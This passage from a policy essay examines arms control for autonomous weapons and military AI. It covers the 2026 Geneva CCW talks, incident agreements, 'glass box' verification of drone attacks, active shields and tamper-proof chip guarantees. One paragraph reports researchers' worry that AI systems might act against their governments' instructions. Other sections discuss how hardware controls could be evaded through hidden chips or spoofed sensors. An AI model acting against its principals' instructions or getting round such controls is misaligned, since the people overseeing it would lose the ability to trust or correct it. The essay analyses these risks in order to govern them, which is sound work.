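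The promises also differ in what they cover. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, which includes assessing a warning as well as launching weapons. A promise that covered only the final launch order would allow a computer to report an attack with nobody in Petrov's position to question it. In 2023 members of the US Congress introduced a bill to legally require human oversight of nuclear launches, but that Congress did not pass it.

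Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons would not prevent a flash war between conventional forces. It would also still permit the delegated retaliation that Russia's Perimeter system allows, because officers rather than machines would send the final order.

### Agreements on incidents

Horowitz suggests a separate Autonomous Incidents Agreement, in which armed forces would share information about where and how they deploy systems that use machine learning. If one of these systems behaved unexpectedly, the other side would have a way to ask about it. The proposal had not become a treaty when Horowitz described it in May 2026. The closest existing measure is a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 60 countries have endorsed. It is not legally binding, and neither Russia nor China was among the original supporters.

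The proposal is modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding, and the two navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships. Their officers also met every year to discuss what had gone wrong. The agreement put no limit on the number or type of ships, which made it easier to accept.

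Rules for autonomous weapons could similarly focus on behaviour the other side can observe. A navy can detect whether a rival's drone approaches its ships or switches on a targeting radar, but it cannot inspect the drone's software. An explanation after an accident would also be more believable if the two sides had already exchanged information about the system involved.

Keeping forces apart would restore some of the time that people had during the Cold War to check a warning. A weapon travelling at the speed of sound covers one kilometre in about three seconds but takes about five minutes to cover 100 kilometres, which is long enough for an officer to check a second sensor. But the 1972 agreement set no fixed distance between ships, because the two navies could not agree on one. A 100-kilometre gap would be even harder to arrange in the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide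 at its narrowest point.

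## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

An incidents agreement would govern how armed forces behave near each other without limiting their weapons. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed limits on autonomous weapons themselves. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years writing an international instrument but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons that can cause excessive suffering or kill civilians and soldiers alike, such as mines and incendiary bombs. Altmann and Sauer point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent, because it banned one military use of lasers in advance and left every other use legal. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

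### From the first meetings to a common text

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the members asked the group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so governments that opposed a treaty could help write the text without committing to one.

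The group met formally for 30 days over the next three years, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Support for a treaty grew during that time. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign coalition, reported that 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. By August 2026, more than 70 had done so, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in the Express Tribune, called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week, Austria complains that a few delegations demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs disappeared. UNODA, the UN's disarmament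 office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before the adoption.

In October, 163 states voted in the First Committee, the part of the UN General Assembly that deals with disarmament, to support a call to negotiate an instrument. A year earlier, 156 had supported a resolution that only asked the experts to finish their draft with future negotiations in view. Neither vote could compel the members of the weapons convention to start negotiating.

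### The conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and was due to end on the 20th. InfoCom, a Greek news site, reports that delegates argued for hours over a few words and finished after four in the morning on the 21st. Diplomats told reporters that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the conference to allow one year for the negotiations. About 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency summarising Reuters.

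The compromise gives the group of experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. Anews, a Turkish news site, reports that the group will develop an instrument on how the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the result could be binding, non-binding or a mixture (Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*).

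Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement, although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate such an instrument, Anews reports. The disputes over procedure also kept the conference from reviewing how members were applying the convention, which was supposed to be its main job.

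The governments had explained their reasons in September. According to the UN transcript, Russia said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States praised the agreed definition and the passages on human judgement. It wanted further work on how existing law applies, with more meetings each year and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

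Reporters named three governments as obstacles in November, but there were others. India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology, while China asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Turkey went further, saying on the experts' last day that their work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, according to a UN transcript. France could accept negotiations but was prepared to settle for less.

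The states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, perhaps through the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Governments negotiated the treaties on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the convention, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might shape public opinion and protect some civilians, but it would not bind the forces most likely to confront each other with swarms. South Africa, which favours a treaty, still warned in September against moving the talks.

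### What the drafts would ban and limit

The *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's working draft as of that December, would prohibit autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering. It would also prohibit attacks on civilians, and any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. Armies must already follow most of these rules with any weapon.

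The more specific provisions concern human control. Under them, states should restrict the types of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. People should be able to switch the weapon off in time, or it should disable itself. It should not be able to change its mission significantly, for example by learning during an operation, without a person's involvement. Before deployment, states should test weapons under realistic conditions, review whether they are legal, train the operators and take steps against automation bias.

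Some of this had been dropped by September. France's delegate listed limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission among the subjects missing from the adopted text, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants two additions, which it set out in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine may fail to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The other would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles. That would rule out autonomous attacks on a civilian bus, which becomes a lawful target while it carries troops. An autonomous weapon might still attack the bus after the troops have got off and civilians have got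 on.

The scope of all these rules depends on how a lethal autonomous weapon is defined. The adopted definition is a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator's intervention. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that this is far too broad, since even a system built to destroy objects can kill people with falling debris. The experts' chair defended a broad reading, stating for the record that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended.

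The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group that people have picked out. The definition covers a drone that searches for any tank of a certain type, but apparently not one sent against a particular formation chosen by an officer. A swarm used in a first strike might therefore fall outside the definition, because silos and parked bombers are at known places and planners could assign every drone its target in advance.

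### What the rules would do in a crisis

These drafts are mainly about protecting civilians, and rules that do this well may do little for crisis stability. Altmann and Sauer describe two swarms watching each other at close range. If the swarms met in an empty stretch of ocean, with no civilians nearby, they might start a war without violating any of the prohibitions.

The Red Cross wants to restrict autonomous weapons to purely military targets, which could even steer them toward the targets of a first strike. Missiles, radars and warships are the safest targets in humanitarian terms because nobody could mistake them for civilian property, but they are also what an attacker would have to destroy in a first strike. The Red Cross is not encouraging such attacks, and its proposal would not make them any more lawful, but it would not discourage them either.

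Limits on the number of attacks would help more. In the earlier model of a flash war, each side answers with 10 per cent more force than it receives, and the fighting grows about 45-fold in 20 rounds. If both sides' weapons had to stop after five rounds and wait for new orders, it would grow only about 2.6-fold. An off switch that worked within seconds would give leaders another chance to intervene. But the December draft lets each government choose its own limit on attacks, and a government that expects its rival to allow 50 rounds has little reason to stop at five.

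The same draft contains nothing specific about nuclear forces or self-replication, and neither subject appears in the chair's outline of the adopted elements. Some general rules might still apply. If a weapon copied itself during an operation, its owner could hardly limit the number of attacks or predict their effects, so using it would probably break the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit. The rules would not affect robot factories, however fast they multiplied, as long as the drones they built complied. The rules would treat an autonomous attack on a nuclear submarine like an attack on any other warship.

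### Checking for autonomy

If the states did agree on a binding ban, they would need a way to check whether others were obeying it. Altmann and Sauer explain that a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look identical, because the difference can be as small as a box ticked on a screen. Counting or measuring drones would therefore not show which ones were autonomous. Few governments would let foreigners read the software that runs their weapons, and Turkey insisted in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code. Even if inspectors could read the software, the owner could change it back within minutes of their departure.

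Watching a drone in flight also reveals little about whether it is autonomous. A drone that sends no radio signals may be autonomous, or a pilot may be steering it through a thin optical fibre, as both sides do in Ukraine. Jamming the signal to see whether the drone carries on would be a hostile act in a crisis, and a drone that did carry on might only be heading for a target its pilot had already chosen. Analysts had the attackers' own videos of Operation Spiderweb and still disagreed about how much the drones had done by themselves.

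Nuclear inspectors faced a seemingly similar problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked alike from outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. A drone's software gives off nothing comparable. Fujimoto and Benz add that methods for working out what an AI system is doing internally are not yet mature enough to settle a dispute between governments.

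### The glass box

Altmann and Sauer therefore suggest investigating attacks afterwards instead of inspecting weapons beforehand. Their idea requires a treaty under which a person must select each target and order each attack. Every relevant weapon system would securely record its sensor data and the commands exchanged with its operators.

Gubrud and Altmann worked out a more detailed version in 2013. For each attack, the system saves the data from just before target selection until the order to fire, and the state keeps this record. A separate device, the "glass box", stores the time of the order and a hash of the record, which is a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one frame of video in the record would change the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash. Unlike an aircraft's black box, the device has a published design, so other states can check how it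 works.

If another state suspects that an attack was a violation, it can ask for the record of that attack. The accused state gives the encrypted record to an international monitoring organisation, which recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the glass box. If the two match, the record has not changed since the attack. Investigators can then see what the operator saw, when the order came and how long anyone had to think about it.

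The records would be easy to store. Thirty seconds of video compressed to five megabits a second takes up about 19 megabytes, so the records of a million attacks would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Many drones explode on their targets, but the operator's control station could hold both the record and the box.

A matching hash shows that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that a person gave the order, because a program in the control station could send the same command. Timing might expose a crude fake. If the record showed one operator approving 60 targets in a minute, an average of one per second, investigators could reasonably conclude that nobody was exercising much judgement. But a better program could add believable delays, or a state could claim to have had ten operators.

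Missing records are another weakness. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 drone attacks and loses 3 per cent of the records to jamming, damage and ordinary faults. It could hide several dozen autonomous attacks among those 300 gaps. It could also keep some drones without a box, and investigators would learn of them only from wreckage or witnesses. Altmann and Sauer think tamper-resistant databases such as blockchains might improve the method. These would make entries harder to delete, but would not help if nobody recorded the attack.

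The monitoring organisation would also need access and authority that no draft so far provides. The December text calls for each state to investigate incidents through its own internal mechanisms and does not mention inspections by others.

Even a perfect glass box would do little to prevent a first strike, because it provides evidence only after an attack. A government that sees a rival's swarm approaching wants to know whether the drones will wait for an order, and it can't learn that from records of earlier attacks. Proof of a treaty violation would be little help once the swarm had destroyed the government's missiles. Fear of later exposure might deter a state that cares about its reputation, but probably not one that expects to win a war within hours.

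The box could be more useful after an accident. If a drone sank a patrol boat during a standoff, the drone's owner could release the record within hours to support its claim of a malfunction. The victim might still suspect a staged accident, but it would have evidence beyond the owner's word. This use would fit the agreement on autonomous incidents that Horowitz proposed and would not require a ban.

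### How this differs from limiting missiles

| | Limits on long-range nuclear weapons | A limit on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Two, with similar forces | 128 in Geneva, each with a veto |
| What inspectors can count | Silos, submarines, bombers and warheads | Drones, but not which of them are autonomous |
| Civilian use | Little for the weapons themselves | Very common in the sensors and software |
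| Cost of cheating | Years for a new silo field, days to months to add warheads | Minutes for a software change |
| Mutual interest | Both sides feared a nuclear war and an expensive race | States fear accidents but disagree on whether autonomy is harmful |

The number of parties is probably the easiest difference to overcome. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, and two or three rivals could make their own agreement about swarms without the rest. A large membership is a bigger problem when the rules require consensus, because the agreement can then be no stricter than the most reluctant state will accept.

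The technology's civilian uses are a harder problem for arms control. Altmann and Sauer mention lidar, the laser sensors used in self-driving cars, whose price had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars by 2017. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large state programme, and export controls can slow a country down by denying it the parts. Drones need no such materials, and a simple pattern-recognition program is enough to make a crude autonomous weapon. Altmann and Sauer therefore want to prohibit a way of using weapons rather than the technology itself, as the protocol on blinding lasers did. But armies gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers, whereas many now expect autonomy to help them win.

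A state could cheat on a ban easily and on a very large scale. If Russia had secretly deployed 100 warheads above New START's limit of 1,550, its deployed force would have grown by about 6 per cent. A software update could make an entire fleet of drones autonomous overnight. The advantage might not last, since a rival with similar drones could send out its own update the next day. A ban would therefore probably leave every advanced army with autonomous software ready to install. That would reduce the gain from cheating in peacetime, but in a crisis each side would have a reason to install the software before the other did.

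Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states might have a mutual interest in human control, because each might do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in control. A state need not trust those people, as long as it thinks them less dangerous than a machine that pursues a military objective without compassion. The superpowers made a similar bargain over missile defences in 1972. But human control makes a weapon slower, so a state that kept people in control could lose a battle to one that had secretly stopped doing so. Cheating on missile defence was less dangerous, because a superpower with submarines at sea could survive quite a lot of it.

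### Nuclear policy as a template

Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, nonetheless call nuclear weapons policy a "satisfactory template" for arms control in military AI. Nuclear diplomacy has the longest record of hostile great powers agreeing on limits and checking them when the stakes were extremely high. Many AI researchers are also familiar with its ideas about deterrence and stability, and Fujimoto and Benz think AI researchers should help lead the design of new verification methods.

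Fujimoto and Benz accept that the comparison is imperfect, since governments built nuclear weapons while private companies lead in AI. AI is also digital and changes quickly, so a treaty may be out of date before negotiators finish it. They also worry that two governments could sign an agreement in good faith and then rely on AI systems that act against their instructions. Neither government could guarantee its own system's behavior, let alone verify the other's.

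One of their proposals is to limit the computing power that armed forces use for AI, since outsiders can measure it more easily than they can judge software. They present the link between computing power and military danger as an untested hypothesis. The link may hold for large systems that plan campaigns or advise commanders, but it looks doubtful for drones, because recognising a parked bomber takes very little computing power. A limit strict enough to prevent that would also rule out ordinary navigation software.

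Fujimoto and Benz also report broader objections to arms control. Critics say openness can reveal a state's weaknesses to an enemy. Some scholars think a successful agreement may make war more likely by upsetting a balance of power that had restrained both sides. Others think treaties cannot change the conflicting interests that cause wars. The expiry of New START also makes the template look less secure than it did a few years ago. Fujimoto and Benz think the ban on germ weapons may be a closer parallel in one respect, since private laboratories and peaceful uses have helped to keep inspections out of that treaty for decades. They expect software to be even harder to verify.

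They reply that these obstacles make the problem more urgent, and they concede that the time for formal limits on AI may not have come. In the meantime they favour confidence-building measures, in which states share information to reduce mistrust without giving up any weapons. This part of the nuclear template could be adopted most easily in the Geneva talks, because even some states that resist a treaty accept it. In September the United States proposed voluntary exchanges about how armed forces apply the law to autonomous weapons, and India supported something similar. Through such exchanges a government could learn how its rival reviews and tests a new drone, but it would still have to rely on the rival's word about whether the drones off its coast would fire without an order.

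## Active shields and other guarantees against a first strike

Some writers want states to rely on hardware rather than on a rival's promises. The hardware could be a weapon that its owner can't use to attack, or a chip that limits what its owner can do with AI. These proposals aim to let a state grow stronger without giving its rivals new reasons to fear a first strike, rather than to ban a class of weapon.

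### Drexler's active shields

Drexler proposed active shields in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The reissue, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), describes two versions of them. One is a defence against dangerous replicators, in which tiny machines would hunt the replicators down much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Engineers would design these machines by building attackers and defenders inside tiny sealed laboratories and letting them fight until the defenders won reliably. Drexler thought this could work because living things have defended themselves against replicators for over a billion years, and because defenders have prepared positions, stockpiles and allies.

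But Drexler also thought that nobody could predict the outcome of an open arms race between states with assemblers. He expected the leading power to gain an overwhelming advantage first and use it to stop anyone from catching up. The shield would then face only what an enemy could build in secret. This makes the defence much easier, but it assumes the dominance that rivals would fear. To protect the whole biosphere, the machines would also have to work inside other countries. It is hard to see how the leading democracies could arrange this without threatening other governments' control of their own territory, which Drexler wanted them to avoid.

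The other version is a defence against nuclear missiles. Drexler accepted that the space defences proposed in the 1980s "smell of offense", since a weapon that can shoot down missiles can also stop a rival from putting up defences. He suggested an automatic system in orbit that would fire only at a massive flight of missiles and would have no way to identify which side had launched them. No general would command it day to day, and it would protect each side from the other, as a sea or a mountain range once did.

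Ordinary missile defences work best against the few missiles that survive a first strike, but this shield would ignore them because of its high threshold. In the earlier example with ten warheads on each missile, the attacker fires 200 missiles and the victim has 40 left. A shield that responded only to flights of more than 100 would try to stop the attack but let the retaliation through. The attacker could send its missiles in smaller groups, but if the groups were far enough apart to count as separate flights, the victim could fire back after the first. The shield would do nothing against an attacker that destroyed the victim's missiles with smuggled drones. Drexler was unsure whether such shields would be practical before assemblers existed.

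### Showing restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a scenario in which the United States seems likely to develop AI that could let it disarm its rivals and dominate them indefinitely. Such dominance may never be possible, but a rival that believes it is coming might attack while it still can. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it gained the power to do so. As one answer, they revive the older idea of an active shield.

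States often try to prove their intentions by doing something costly. Patell and Guest use a simple game to explain why spending money in advance would not prove peaceful intentions here. An aggressive state needs time to become dominant, so it has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack than a peaceful state does, and it would match whatever the peaceful state spent.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it has to be at least as large as the gain from dominance. Public promises put a government's reputation at risk, though a country that dominated the world might not care. It is also unclear whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy.

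Intentions can also change, since a new president may be more aggressive and an old one may be tempted by new power. Let *c* be the rival's loss from attacking now, *V* its loss if the leading state later turns on it, and *p* the chance that this happens. In the game, the rival holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*.

Ellsberg's critical risk also applies to preventive attack. If the rival would lose 20 by attacking now and 100 by being dominated later, it will tolerate up to a 20 per cent chance of domination before it attacks.

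Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hardest to make credible when rivals are sure that the United States will become dominant. It is easier when rivals doubt that AI can confer such power, that the United States will get it first, or that it would use it against them. In the example, a rival that is certain the United States will become dominant holds back only if it puts the chance of American aggression at 20 per cent or less. If the rival instead sees a 50 per cent chance that such power is possible and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get it first, the chance of American dominance is 30 per cent. The rival will then hold back even if it thinks a dominant United States would be 65 per cent likely to turn on it, because the overall risk is 19.5 per cent.

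These doubts may fade as the technology improves, just when reassurance matters most. But Patell and Guest point out that reassurance need not last forever. A rival that expects to catch up in ten years, for example, needs to feel safe only until then.

They suggest several modest measures that the United States could combine. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that its AI models are trained to follow, and give Congress more control over first strikes. The details matter, because a quick attack by machines might have fallen outside a 2014 bill on war powers, which covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Some measures could also backfire. For example, new rules for secret weapons designed by AI might convince rivals that such weapons would soon exist.

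Other ideas are much more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Or an automatic switch could cut the power to American military data centres when sensors detected an American first strike, but a rival would then have a reason to fake evidence of one.

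### Three conditions for a shield

Patell and Guest use "active shield" to mean a weapon with built-in limits on attacking, such as a lock that opens only when an enemy has attacked. States already put locks on nuclear weapons that stop an individual from firing without permission, but the government that holds the codes can still fire them.

A shield reassures rivals only if they are confident that the lock works, that the owner can't remove it and that the owner isn't building replacements without locks. Verifying this is harder than inspecting a weapon's software, which is itself a problem in the Geneva talks, because someone also has to monitor the factories. Locked weapons must also make up a large enough share of the arsenal that the owner couldn't attack with the rest. Finally, it must be difficult for either side to make the lock register an attack that hasn't happened or fail to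 detect one that has.

The owner probably runs many of the sensors, so it is well placed to deceive the lock. It could feed in a recording of a missile attack, which would open the lock and let the owner fire at a country that had done nothing. In 1979 the training tape caused a false alarm of this kind by accident in the American warning system. The owner could also stage a real attack on itself. In August 1939 German agents posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, which gave Hitler a pretext for invading Poland the next day.

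A rival wants instead to hide a real attack so that the weapons stay locked. Requiring stronger evidence of an attack would make the lock harder to open with a forgery, but easier to keep shut by jamming the sensors. Patell and Guest add that the two sides might struggle to agree on the criteria for unlocking the weapons, because each would argue for conditions it secretly knew how to fake.

A simpler rule would limit where a weapon can operate, because a weapon can establish its own position much more easily than it can determine who started a war. Patell and Guest give the example of an American Minuteman III missile that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace. But such a missile could not retaliate either, so it would no longer deter anyone. The rule suits short-range defences better.

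Patell and Guest don't think a guarantee against a first strike has to be perfect. If a first strike would probably fail and a defensive response would probably succeed, rivals would already have less to fear.

### Guarantees built into AI chips

A related proposal would control the computers that might design a disarming weapon. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could then sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than a certain amount of computing", without revealing the exact amount or how the model works. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its signing keys and could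 also disable the AI chip permanently.

The processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. For example, it might block a very large training job unless several governments had approved it. It could also stop working if its owner failed to install an agreed update every few months.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply the idea to nuclear deterrence. A state could guarantee that it would not develop technology that undermined other countries' nuclear forces. A treaty can limit known technologies without special chips, as the ABM Treaty did for missile defence. Unforeseen inventions are harder to rule out, because checking for them would mean monitoring a country's whole research system. Aarne and Petrie think this might become possible if AI running on these chips did most of the research.

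Aarne and Petrie also discuss a guarantee against powerful non-nuclear weapons that threaten others. A state might train the AI that controls its drones to refuse offensive missions and use the chips to prove this. They call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report. They admit that a chip would have difficulty detecting whether it was flying a drone at all, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs. Even people may disagree about what counts as defence, because it could include attacking missiles that are about to be launched.

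A weaker state might reject such a guarantee even if it could verify the leader's compliance. By the time a dangerous invention appeared, the weaker state would be far behind in wealth and technology and have little bargaining power left. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect weaker states to press early for guarantees that preserve the balance of power, such as limits on computing, a veto over large training runs or access to the leader's best models. The leader would rather keep its advantage and promise not to threaten anyone.

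### What exists and what doesn't

| Part of the proposals | State of development |
|---|---|
| Encryption and signed statements about a chip's settings | On sale |
| Counters that record how much work a chip does | On sale, but not secure against the chip's owner |
| Tamper-proof meters and guarantee processors | Designs only |
| Reliable tests for dangerous abilities in an AI model | Unsolved research problem |
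| Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack | Concept only |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were the least mature. On-chip meters had no working prototypes as of April 2026. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take leading chip companies 18 months to four years, and that putting them into enough chips would take another four years. Work that began this year would finish between about 2031 and 2034. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device outside the chip that would record a data centre's network traffic for later checking. Such devices might be quicker to install, but the paper offers only a schematic design.

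States would also have to trust the factories. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests publishing the processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in a thousand. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, these tests would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 100, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, and a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

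Chips outside the system are a bigger gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but had traced only 15 per cent of them to specific buildings. Epoch was looking only for large sites, and a determined inspectorate would find more. But satellites may miss data centres that use less than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power.

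### Attack by other means

The old objection to missile defence applies even to a shield that can't attack. If the shield protects its owner perfectly, the owner can attack by other means without fearing retaliation. In the earlier arithmetic, S falls from 90 towards zero whether the attack uses missiles, drones or tanks. Ronald Reagan partly conceded the point in the March 1983 speech that launched his missile defence programme, when he said that defences paired with offensive weapons could look like a policy of aggression.

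The objection applies only partly to Drexler's missile shield if it really does let small retaliatory strikes through, because its owner can still be hurt. It would apply fully to a shield that stopped every missile. Patell and Guest answer the objection by requiring that shields make up enough of the arsenal, which leaves the owner few weapons to attack with. But no nuclear power is close to meeting that condition, and one that tried would have to lock or scrap most of the weapons it now relies on.

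The chip guarantees do better on this test, in principle. They don't protect their owner from retaliation, so they give it no new freedom to attack. For them, "other means" would be research that the guarantee doesn't cover, done on hidden chips or by human scientists. Useful discoveries are also a problem, because a better ocean sensor built for climate research might also find submarines.

The obvious way to reassure a rival is to share the shield, and Reagan offered to do so. At their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev answered that he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not even share equipment for dairies. He had reason to doubt it, because the United States would probably have finished its own shield first, and the Soviet Union would have been most exposed while it waited for a copy. The Soviet Union would also have had to wonder whether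 the copy contained a hidden off switch.

Better engineering might ease the second worry. Drexler suggested that rivals could build a shield together, or that one side could build it and let the others inspect the key parts. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make the protective cases for the other's chips, so that neither could easily tamper with its own chips. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* proposes a shield with many independent parts that monitor each other and can jointly overpower any part that goes rogue. However, an alliance that controlled enough parts could also overpower the rest.

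The objection would still apply to an honest and simultaneous exchange if the two sides' other forces were unequal. During the Cold War NATO kept the option of using nuclear weapons first because it feared it could not stop the larger Soviet armies without them. Pakistan relies on its nuclear weapons against India for much the same reason. If both sides had perfect missile shields, the side with the stronger army would gain the most.

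Sharing works better for defences that protect only the weapons a state would use to retaliate. Suppose the United States and Russia gave each other equipment to defend missile submarines in port against small drones. Each side's cities would still be exposed to retaliation, so neither could attack more safely, and both would have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Schelling's proposal to pay for a rival's warning system follows the same reasoning.
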